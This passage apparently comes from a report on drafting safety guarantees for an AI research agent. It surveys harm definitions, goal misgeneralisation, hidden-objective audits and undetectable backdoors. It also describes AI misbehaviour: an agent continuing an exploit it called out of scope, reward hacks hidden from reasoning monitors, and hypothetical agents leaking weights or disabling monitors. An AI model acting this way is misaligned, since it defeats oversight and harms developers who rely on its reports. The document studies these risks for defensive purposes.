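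QACI and PreDCA show that a goal defined by a procedure can have a mathematical form, but a verifier can't yet use either one. To check the research agent against QACI, somebody would have to find a particular file in a mathematical description of the universe and compute what a person would have written in a history that never happened. Even with unlimited computing power, the developer would need a reason to think the formula returns what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe reflective equilibrium, the philosophical ideal of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together, as underdefined and disputed. Coherent extrapolated volition is close enough to that ideal to have the same problem.

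### Forbidden outcomes and the meaning of harm

A list of outcomes that must not happen is much easier to write, but developers have still been vague about it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers found that Google DeepMind's safety case gave examples of "severe harm", such as cyberattacks and self-proliferation, but no formal definition. They expected something like the injury scales that carmakers use. Google DeepMind had said elsewhere that the exact threshold was for society to decide. That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but someone has to set the threshold before anyone can say whether severe harm is likely.

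*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets specific limits in its example safety case, which is for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. It counts as unacceptable any loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products that the company builds with the agent. People may dispute these limits, but they can check whether an event exceeds them. The limits don't settle which losses the agent is responsible for. If a customer loses more than $10 million after buying a product that the agent helped to write, someone still has to decide whether the agent caused the loss.

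Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a definition for this. They start from a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. They add a utility u between 0 and 1 for every outcome, and a default utility d, which is roughly what the affected person was entitled to expect. An event harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The actual outcome o has a utility below the default: u(o) < d.
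2. There is an alternative event such that the actual event, rather than the alternative, caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

They speak of strict harm if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse than o.

"Caused" here covers cases that are missed by the everyday test of asking what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the research agent leaks a model an hour before a hacker would have leaked it anyway. The model would have leaked even without the agent's action, so on the everyday test the agent did no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow the analyst to hold some actual facts fixed while changing the event. One such fact is that the hacker did not leak the model. If that is held fixed, there would have been no leak without the agent's action, so the agent caused it.

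Their main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead. It has time to drive into the safety fence, which would injure its driver, Bob, but not enough time to hand him the controls under its ten-second rule. If hitting the fence has a utility of 0.5, the collision 0 and no injury 1, and the default is 1, then driving into the fence harms Bob. It does not strictly harm him if the only alternative was to do nothing, since the collision would have been worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which alternatives to count. It doesn't settle their argument, and Beckers and colleagues say it isn't meant to.

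The default works in a similar way. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter if the waiter was entitled to expect one, as in the United States, but not where nobody expects tips. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for setting the default d and regard this flexibility as an advantage. It is useful for analysing disputes, but in a guarantee the developer has to fix d and the list of alternatives in advance, because otherwise it can change the verdict by changing the model.

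Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), measure harm by comparing the outcome with that of a default action instead of with a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that on this account a doctor who follows the guidelines never harms anyone, even when a patient has a terrible allergic reaction to the drug, because following the guidelines is the default. *Counterfactual harm* offers a reply of sorts, which is that for single actions, Beckers and colleagues' strict harm is essentially the paper's own measure maximized over all possible default actions, with a cut-off added. If so, the two accounts are more similar than they appear.

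Definitions like these cause more trouble when someone uses them to rank options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, criticise the simplest version, in which a treatment harms a patient if he or she would have done better under the existing one. They imagine three ways to deal with latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Outcomes, from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects) |
|---|---|
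| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. Weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. But at least two-thirds of patients would do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A hospital that made the less harmful choice each time would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and end up with a more harmful option than it started with. Expected utility would avoid this cycle by ranking all three options equally, since each has an average outcome of 3.5.

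This is mostly a warning against telling the agent to choose whatever harms least. A limit on harm doesn't rank options, so it avoids the circle. But adding up harm across people is a problem for limits too. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern show in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) that simply summing each person's expected harm can give inappropriate answers.

Deciding whether an event caused harm, as Beckers and colleagues define it, is computationally intractable in general. They expect the relevant causal models to be small enough to check every case. That seems right for one car and one fence, but doubtful for a research cluster where the agent starts thousands of programs. There, the developer might do better to forbid specific, recognisable events than to forbid "harm".

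### A constitution in ordinary language

Developers also write principles in plain language and train a model to judge and revise its own outputs by them, a method called Constitutional AI. Such a text can cover far more than a list of events. But φ has to assign a number to each combination of policy and world model, and a text doesn't do that unless somebody reads and applies it.

Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine how they apply to a concrete case. In a substantial share of the examples that people label to train models, the principles conflict or favour neither answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses two public datasets to measure how much discretion this leaves labellers, and finds it excessive and largely unscrutinised. In one example, labellers who give different priority to reducing a patient's anxiety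 prefer different answers to the same question.

The developer could make the constitution formal by naming an interpreter. φ would then be the probability that a particular panel or grading model finds a breach during the year. This defines every term, but the agent now has to satisfy the interpreter, and the constitution matters only through the interpreter's readings. If the interpreter is a model that the agent can study, the agent could learn which breaches the interpreter overlooks.

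*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a more cautious method, in which people state the harmful event in ordinary language and the system assigns probabilities to several readings of the statement. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the estimated probability of the event by more than a set amount, compared with not answering. Uncertainty about what "leak" means would then make the system more careful. The method still depends on the system considering the right reading and giving it more than a tiny probability.

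### Whether any fixed goal is enough

So far the drafter has been looking for a good φ to write down once. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed specification is enough for alignment that has to survive growing capability, new situations and increasing autonomy. He combines three older problems:

- The is-ought gap: facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose.
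- Value pluralism: values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so no utility function can represent them completely.
- The extended frame problem: a capable system changes the world in ways that change what the words in its specification mean.

He thinks that each problem has partial remedies but that these remedies undermine each other. For example, a developer could avoid a common scale by keeping several objectives separate. But the agent still has to act, and each action favours some objectives over others. No facts about people's choices can determine which objectives it should favour, and the meaning of the objectives may change while it works.

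This argument is persuasive against writing down human values and having a powerful system maximise them permanently, but it is weaker against setting a limit on what the system may do. The developer can adopt a rule such as "do not copy a model off the cluster" without deriving it from data about what people choose. People with very different values can agree on that rule. If several permitted experiments reflect different values, the agent satisfies the limit whichever one it picks.

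The frame problem does affect limits. Suppose the drafter defines a leak as a copy of the weight files on an outside computer. The agent, or anyone else, might then train a small model to imitate the large one and send that out. The weight files would never move, but the developer would lose most of what the rule was meant to protect. A capable research agent might well invent something that makes the current definition obsolete in the same way.

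The natural remedy is to revise φ regularly, and the agent's guarantee already lapses after a year or a million runs. Spizzirri calls this periodic re-closure and says that each revision only replaces an old snapshot with a newer one. He wants a system whose values keep forming through its interaction with people, but he admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable. Such a system would also leave the developer with nothing definite to guarantee. He doesn't claim to have proved that no fixed approach could work, and he accepts fixed specifications for bounded, task-specific tools under outside monitoring. The research agent only partly fits that description, since it has monitors but isn't confined to one task. A short guarantee period with a narrow φ seems a reasonable answer to Spizzirri for now, though less so as the agent becomes able to change more of its surroundings within the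 period.

Großmann adds that an AI system can shift the target it is judged by, which he calls performative target shift. Suppose φ requires the agent to do what the research staff approve of. After a year of reading the agent's summaries, the staff may have come to approve of things they would once have refused, such as long runs that nobody supervises. If φ follows their current approval, the agent can satisfy it by changing their minds, even without trying to. Tying φ to what they approved of on the first day ignores everything they have sensibly learned since. It would be safer for the guarantee to freeze the text of φ and let people revise it openly without the agent's involvement. This only reduces the agent's influence, though, because the people revising the text still work with the agent.

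Gabriel and Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) that neither human intentions nor the common formula "helpful, honest and harmless" gives AI systems enough guidance, and that neither can be justified to everyone the systems affect. They propose aligning AI systems with principles that come out of a fair process. People who disagree about values may still accept such principles because of how they reached them.

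*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of one such process on people. Across five studies with 2,508 participants, those who chose a principle for an AI system without knowing their own position were more likely to prioritize the worst-off than those who knew it, and more likely to endorse that choice on reflection. The experiments show that people can carry out such a process and that it affects the outcome, but not that it is the right process.

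Großmann agrees that this is more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Spizzirri raises a similar objection to procedures in general. Both are right that choosing a process is a value judgement. A process is still useful for a guarantee because, unlike coherent extrapolated volition, a committee that meets, hears objections and votes produces a text that people can read. An auditor can also check whether the committee followed its own rules. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* would extend the process beyond the start of deployment, so that people affected by a system's decisions could demand reasons and contest them, much as they can with decisions by public health officials.

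### The agent's goal clause, broad and narrow

The broad version of the research agent's clause could read:

> The agent does what the developer's research staff would endorse if they fully understood its actions and their consequences, and it does no serious harm to anyone.

This clause covers almost all bad behaviour, but it leaves out nearly everything needed to apply it. It doesn't explain what "fully understood" would involve or what to do when the staff disagree. For "serious harm", it doesn't specify a default utility or list the alternatives. Without these details, nobody could say whether the chance of breaching it is 0.5% or 50%.

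The narrow version gives up most of that coverage:

> A severe violation occurs if the agent takes itself outside its conditions or if any of the following happens:
>
> - A copy of any of the developer's models, or of a model trained to imitate one, reaches a computer outside the research cluster without a release signed by two named people.
> - The agent changes the code, data or tests for a later model, and the change log omits the change or describes it falsely.
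> - The agent disables, alters or gets around a monitor, a log or a limit on its own permissions.
>
> An unclear event counts as a violation unless a review panel from outside the research team finds otherwise and gives written reasons. The panel approves this list before the first run, and only the panel can change it. The agent takes no part in drafting changes, and any change suspends the guarantee until the developer renews it.

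An agent could satisfy all of this and still do great damage. It could run a dangerous experiment and log it truthfully. It could persuade the two named people to sign a release they should have refused, or put the method for building a model into a public report without copying any model. It could help build a product that injures people years later. It could also evade "describes it falsely" by giving a description that is true but misleading. The developer should list these omissions beside the clause, since the 0.5% doesn't cover them.

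The narrow clause can be stated formally, or nearly so. "Copy", "outside" and "signed" can be defined in a world model of the cluster, and the panel's findings can settle the remaining cases, though part of φ then depends on human judgement. Nobody can currently write a full statement of what people want from the agent this way. A reward, a learned reward or even an idealised procedure can be expressed mathematically, but only after someone has chosen how behaviour reveals goals, which utility counts as the default, or whose reading of a text is final. No proof supports those choices, so the drafter has to list them as assumptions.

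## Stating a claim about what the system has learned to want

The goal clause lists the events that count as severe violations, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid them. Suppose the developer trains two versions of the research agent, and both keep every model on the cluster in all 10,000 trial jobs. One has acquired a stable tendency to keep models secure, while the other tends to keep its monitors satisfied and never had an unmonitored way to move a model off the cluster during the trials. Their records are identical, so nobody can tell the two versions apart by studying them, even though the versions would behave differently if the monitors failed.

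A claim about learned motivation is meant to cover that day. The developer chooses the training objective, but training only selects for good scores on it, and more than one motivation can produce good scores.

### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a gap of this kind in a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

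Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than the training reward. This differs from reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a badly chosen reward. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, and the agent scored badly on it. They also distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence, which can only cause accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach much worse states.

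In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned the right goal by continuing to learn in the changed levels without reward information. But varying the coin's position in training requires someone to suspect that the position is the problem, and continuing to learn in the changed levels requires access to the new conditions.

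Other confusions are harder to guess in advance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

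The research agent's training probably contains many such coincidences. Keeping models secure might always go together with satisfying the monitors, following the latest instruction and leaving the network settings alone. The developer can only separate security from the alternatives it thinks of.

Even in CoinRun, it took extra work to establish what goal the agent had learned. Its behaviour fitted both "go right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each situation is. The critic gave its highest values to being at the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to those values. One training run had therefore produced two networks with different wrong goals.

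A guarantee that includes a claim such as "the agent wants to go right" needs a definition of "wants". Researchers have proposed definitions based on how a system behaves, on how it would respond if its actions had different consequences, and on what it computes internally.

### Goals that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The calculation goes as follows:

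1. Choose a utility function U, which represents the suspected goal.
2. For every level of expected utility that the system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. This gives a range of models, from clumsy pursuers of U to perfect ones.
3. Find the model that best predicts the system's actual choices, and measure how much better it does than guessing at random.

In symbols, for a policy π,

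> MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at each decision, |dom(D)| is the number of options, and the maximum is over the model policies π* from step 2.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model assigns that choice a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual choices is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options.

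A behavioural version of the agent's clause could read:

> Across the jobs in the operating domain, the agent's goal-directedness towards severe violations is below a stated threshold.

Every term in this sentence is defined once there is a world model, but the sentence still has several faults as a guarantee. One is that MEG ignores direction, so an agent that carefully prevents leaks scores as high for "leaking" as one that carefully causes them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest fixing this by making the score negative when the policy does worse than chance at the goal.

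Rare opportunities are a bigger problem. If one job in a million offers a chance to leak a model, the other jobs add nothing to the score, so an agent that always took the chance would average less than one millionth per job. The score also depends on the conditions in which it is measured. In the CoinRun training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were the same event, so both goals would get the same score there.

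The drafter must also choose which outcomes to measure. Given a rich enough class of utility functions, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. An agent can also score low on every listed outcome while pursuing an unlisted one. When the utility function is unknown, the method searches for the one that fits best, but for complicated classes of functions this search yields only a lower bound on goal-directedness. A guarantee would need an upper bound, because the developer wants to show that the agent is not strongly directed towards leaks.

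However, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, it is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. So the developer could measure what the agent does with gateway traffic instead of following each file to its final destination, provided that models can leave the cluster only through the gateway.

Langosco and colleagues use a related definition. They ask whether an agent's path through a game is better explained by some reward it might be pursuing or by a fixed rule that happens to produce that path. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it headed for the goal's former location, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and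 that it is hard to say in advance how likely each possible reward is.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Dropping the clause for that reason seems too strong a response. A drafter can fix the variables in writing, as with the specification, and readers can then dispute the choice. But the score would show only how well the listed goals predict the agent's behaviour in the measured conditions, not whether the agent has any dangerous goals in general.

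### Goals that respond to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but nobody thinks it is trying to, and it does not meet this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

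In one example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse knows, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left.

The same method can separate what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. A developer could test an agent that keeps asking for wider internet access by giving it jobs where the internet doesn't help and checking whether it still asks.

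For the guarantee, the developer might first try to require that the agent's choices don't depend on whether an action causes a leak. That would be a mistake, because a good agent should stop using a command once it learns that the command leaks models. The clause has to fix a direction:

> When the agent learns that an action has become more likely to cause a severe violation, and the action's other effects stay the same, the agent does not become more likely to take it.

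Let *h* be everything the agent has seen so far except the risk that its information attaches to an action *a*, and let *q* be that risk. The condition is then

> π(a | h, q′) ≤ π(a | h, q) whenever q′ > q.

This condition is closer to what people mean by not wanting something. An agent that likes leaking models would fail it, and one that avoids leaks would pass. But an agent that carelessly leaks models at a steady rate would also pass, so the condition can only supplement the limits on events.

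A trained system may not count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. They say that a policy whose weights no longer change is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt to new consequences, but that the training process that produced it is an agent. They treat a thermostat the same way, because it would not adjust if someone turned the heater into a cooler, though its designers would have built a different thermostat for a cooler. The research agent is somewhere in between, because its weights stay fixed during a job, but it reads documentation and error messages and can change its plan when those change.

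The method also relies on strong assumptions. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals if every agent chooses optimally in every situation and the experimenter can change any relevant mechanism in a way the agents notice. But real agents make mistakes, and the developer doesn't want to make leaks easier just to test the agent. It would have to simulate the change instead, and an agent that recognised the simulation could pass without meeting the condition in real use.

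### Goals inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything, though the person who designed it was one.

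Training is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it also runs a search, and the objective of that search its mesa-objective. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective could be "reach a door" or "reach something red". In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, these objectives would lead it to different places. In the most worrying version, the network has learned what the training objective is and satisfies it only as a means to some other end, so its behaviour in training reveals very little about that end.

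An internal clause might read:

> No part of the agent both represents an objective under which a severe violation scores higher than its absence and uses that objective to choose between plans.

A true claim about what the system has learned to want would be more useful than a behavioural score. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in new conditions, because it computes its actions from that objective. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar argument for looking inside networks, but in 2024 they judged that this research was still at an early stage.

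The word "represents" is hard to define for a trained network. The objective of a program that people wrote might be a labelled line of code, but researchers have no general definition of when a pattern of numbers in a network stands for something like a leaked model. The clause may also cover the wrong thing, because a network could leak models through a collection of habits without any search. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. The research agent also writes plans and notes to itself, so part of its objective could be in a text file, and no single place in the weights would contain all of it.

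### Evidence from audits

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors can find a language model's hidden objective. They taught a model about errors in the reward models that developers use to score such systems, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. It went on to exploit others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model queries and did not find it.

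This is encouraging, but the developer can't estimate a success rate from four teams and one model. The training data also contained material about the errors, which the teams with access to the data could find. A motive that arises by accident may leave no such evidence there.

A rough calculation shows how good an audit would have to be. Suppose there is a 10% chance before the audit that the agent has a motive to cause severe violations, and that the audit misses a quarter of such motives and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.9), or about 2.7%. The guarantee allows 0.5% for the failure of all its assumptions together. To get down to 0.5%, the audit would have to catch more than 95% of such motives. If the starting figure were 1%, an audit that misses a quarter would be enough, since it would leave about 0.25%. How good the audit must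 be therefore depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody has measured.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) may eventually help with that figure. It introduces a formal framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more common in a model during reinforcement learning. A developer who knew that training was making a bad trait more common could raise the starting estimate for that trait or change the training. But someone has to name the trait before anyone can measure how common it is.

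### Evidence from written reasoning

Many current systems write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes the text is incriminating. Großmann quotes reasoning that the evaluation organisation METR recorded from one of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face. The agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded "We should continue". This is strong evidence that the agent had not simply misunderstood its limits.

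Clean reasoning is much weaker evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
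|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks the reasoning did not mention | up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was becoming more honest. But if the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer saw the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

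The run was small and was not part of training a production model, and even at the end the reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks, so written reasoning remains well worth reading. But the result fits earlier studies, cited by Großmann, which found that training against a monitor of written reasoning can encourage concealment. The developer should therefore record whether any reward or penalty ever depended on the agent's reasoning. Without that record, an auditor can't tell how much weight to give reasoning that shows no sign of misbehavior.

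Some models may also be able to shape their reasoning without such a penalty. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its written reasoning than any current model, and that people didn't know this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this control did not exist yet.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might greatly improve audits, but there is a theoretical limit on what inspectors can learn from a network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a program that approves loans. The company adds a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by making tiny changes to it, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

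If the bank can only submit applications and look at the answers, the company can hide the backdoor with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The program checks whether an application contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that triggers the backdoor.

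A stronger theorem covers a bank that has the whole network and its training data. Here the company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method needs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network. The theorem has conditions:

- Somebody plants the backdoor deliberately and keeps the key.
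- The inspector has limited computing time.
- Certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One of the constructions relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.
- The network is of a simple kind that uses random features, such as one with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question.

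Under these conditions, any efficient verifier approves honest and backdoored networks at almost the same rate. One that never approves a backdoored network must therefore reject nearly all honest ones too. So no fast, general inspection of a network's weights can reliably certify that the network contains no hidden bad behaviour.

The theorem's proof relies on someone choosing the random numbers to match a secret. Nobody does that in honest training, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such cases. A developer can largely block the white-box attack by supplying the random numbers itself, a remedy that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss. This is harder if the research agent runs the training job, so the theorem matters more for the models the agent helps build than for the agent itself.

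*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, studies when a defender can win. In its version of the game, the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, which prevents the attacker from picking one that is unusually hard to catch. With unlimited computing time, defending against backdoors is exactly as hard as learning the functions. With limited computing time, defending is strictly easier than learning, but it becomes impossible for functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can efficiently work out how. A developer might therefore have a real chance of defending a restricted kind of network, even if defending every possible program is impossible.

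*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. Suppose an attacker trains a model on a set of inputs, each labelled as a trigger or not, and the finished model reliably misbehaves on new triggers and only on those. Then the training procedure has learned to recognise triggers from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate recogniser. If a trigger rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agree with this, since none produced a working backdoor that the defender could not recover.

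Ordinary training looks more like this than like tampering with random numbers, which is some reason to think that accidental bad tendencies won't have cryptographic protection. But the defender in Kaneko's proof starts with labelled examples of triggers. The developer of the research agent has no examples of situations in which the agent would leak a model, and Kaneko treats getting such examples as a separate problem from the one he solves.

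### Leaving motives out

A drafter might prefer, with good reason, to limit the agent's actions and not mention its motives. People care about leaks and sabotage whatever the cause, and limits on them are easier to define than any of the motives above. Großmann notes that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none, so a guarantee about motives alone would miss some harm and rule out some harmless agents.

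A limit on the agent's actions works best where the agent is unable to do the harm. If a model can leave the cluster only after two people have entered physical keys, the developer can base its argument on the locks, and the agent's motives hardly matter (unless it can influence those people). Where the agent could do the harm, the limit is a prediction about what it will choose. The clean trial jobs can't support a prediction as strong as the failure budget requires, so the developer needs something more, and one of the few candidates is a reason to believe that the agent doesn't seek out violations. The failure budget also has to allow for shared causes of failure, and a motive is one.

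A developer can combine the two approaches. Anthropic (2025) did something like this in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. It argued that the models had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks and, separately, that they lacked consistent dangerous goals. It based the second claim on an alignment audit and monitoring, and considered whether deception could have distorted that evidence. Limiting the claim to consistent goals is sensible because a dangerous impulse that appears in one run but not the next can't sustain a plan that needs many copies to cooperate for weeks, though it can still do damage.

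So it seems best to guarantee the limits on events and to list the claim about motives among the assumptions A. If the claim turns out to be false, the developer knows which part of its argument has failed. The developer can also rely less on the claim by taking permissions away from the agent.

### The agent's clause on motives

The causal condition is the most suitable one for the research agent. It has a direction, people can test it with pairs of jobs that differ in one fact, and it doesn't require anyone to decode the network. The clause can read:

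The developer assumes that the agent is not drawn towards severe violations, meaning that when the agent learns an action has become more likely to cause one, and the action's other effects stay the same, it does not become more likely to take that action. Before the first run, an outside team with access to the weights, training data and training records looks for motives that would make this assumption false. The team first tests its methods on practice models with planted motives and reports how many it missed. The developer does not reward or penalise the agent for what it writes in its reasoning. Reasoning that shows an intention to cause a severe violation suspends the guarantee, but the absence of such reasoning is not enough to support the assumption. The developer states the chance that the assumption is false and counts it towards the 0.5% allowed for all assumptions. If that chance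 is too high, the developer removes the permissions that make the agent's motives matter, or does not start the agent.

The assumption in the first paragraph can be stated formally, given a world model that defines the violations and a rule for telling the agent about the risk of an action. A claim about goal-directedness can be too, once someone has chosen the outcomes to measure. The internal version of that claim can be stated formally for a program with a known planner and a labelled objective, but not yet for a large trained network.

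Establishing whether the assumption is true is much harder. An outside team can check parts of it, but no audit so far supports a figure as small as 0.5% for an agent like this one. The condition also has to hold for every history *h* that the agent could meet during its million runs, and testers can try only a small fraction of those histories.

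## Bounding behaviour on inputs never tested

However long the testing goes on, the research agent will meet inputs in use that nobody tried, and the guarantee has to cover those too. An input here means everything the agent receives during a run, from the assignment to the web pages and error messages. Let r(x) be the probability that the agent commits a severe violation on input x. (It is a probability because language models choose their words partly at random.) The developer can claim three different things about r:

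- The failure rate on a fixed distribution D of inputs is at most ε: E[r(x)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D.
- The worst case within a defined set X of inputs, such as every small change to a known input, is at most ε: r(x) ≤ ε for every x in X.
- The worst case over all inputs is at most ε: r(x) ≤ ε for every x whatsoever.

Suppose the agent leaks a model whenever it reads one particular sentence, and the sentence turns up in one job in a billion. The failure rate is then 1 in a billion, ten times better than the failure budget requires, but the worst case is a certain leak. Anyone who discovers the sentence can put it on a web page, and the agent's operating domain allows pages with any text. A low failure rate is therefore weak protection against people who can choose the inputs. (The agent's own actions also affect what it reads next, which is a matter for the world model.)

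### How many clean runs the budget needs

After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is almost exactly 3/n, so after the 10,000 clean trial jobs it was about 3 in 10,000. The failure budget of 1% a year comes to 1 in 100 million per run. To show that the agent meets it, the developer would need about 300 million clean runs, or 300 years of the agent's use.

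The guarantee allows only 0.5% for violations while its assumptions hold, which doubles the number of tests needed to 600 million. A single failure during the tests would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would still pass one time in twenty, and cutting this to one time in 200 raises the bound from 3/n to 5.3/n.

Aviation engineers ran into the same limit long ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years.

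They also considered two ways to avoid this problem. Engineers could fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one program from an earlier experiment, the fitted curve implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Engineers could also run several separately written versions of a program and choose the output by vote, which works well only if the versions rarely fail together. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

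Butler and Finelli did find an exception for slow software that testers can run fast. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. The research agent is a little like this. It gets only a million jobs a year, and the developer can run as many copies as it can pay for, so 300 million test runs would be very expensive but would not have to take centuries.

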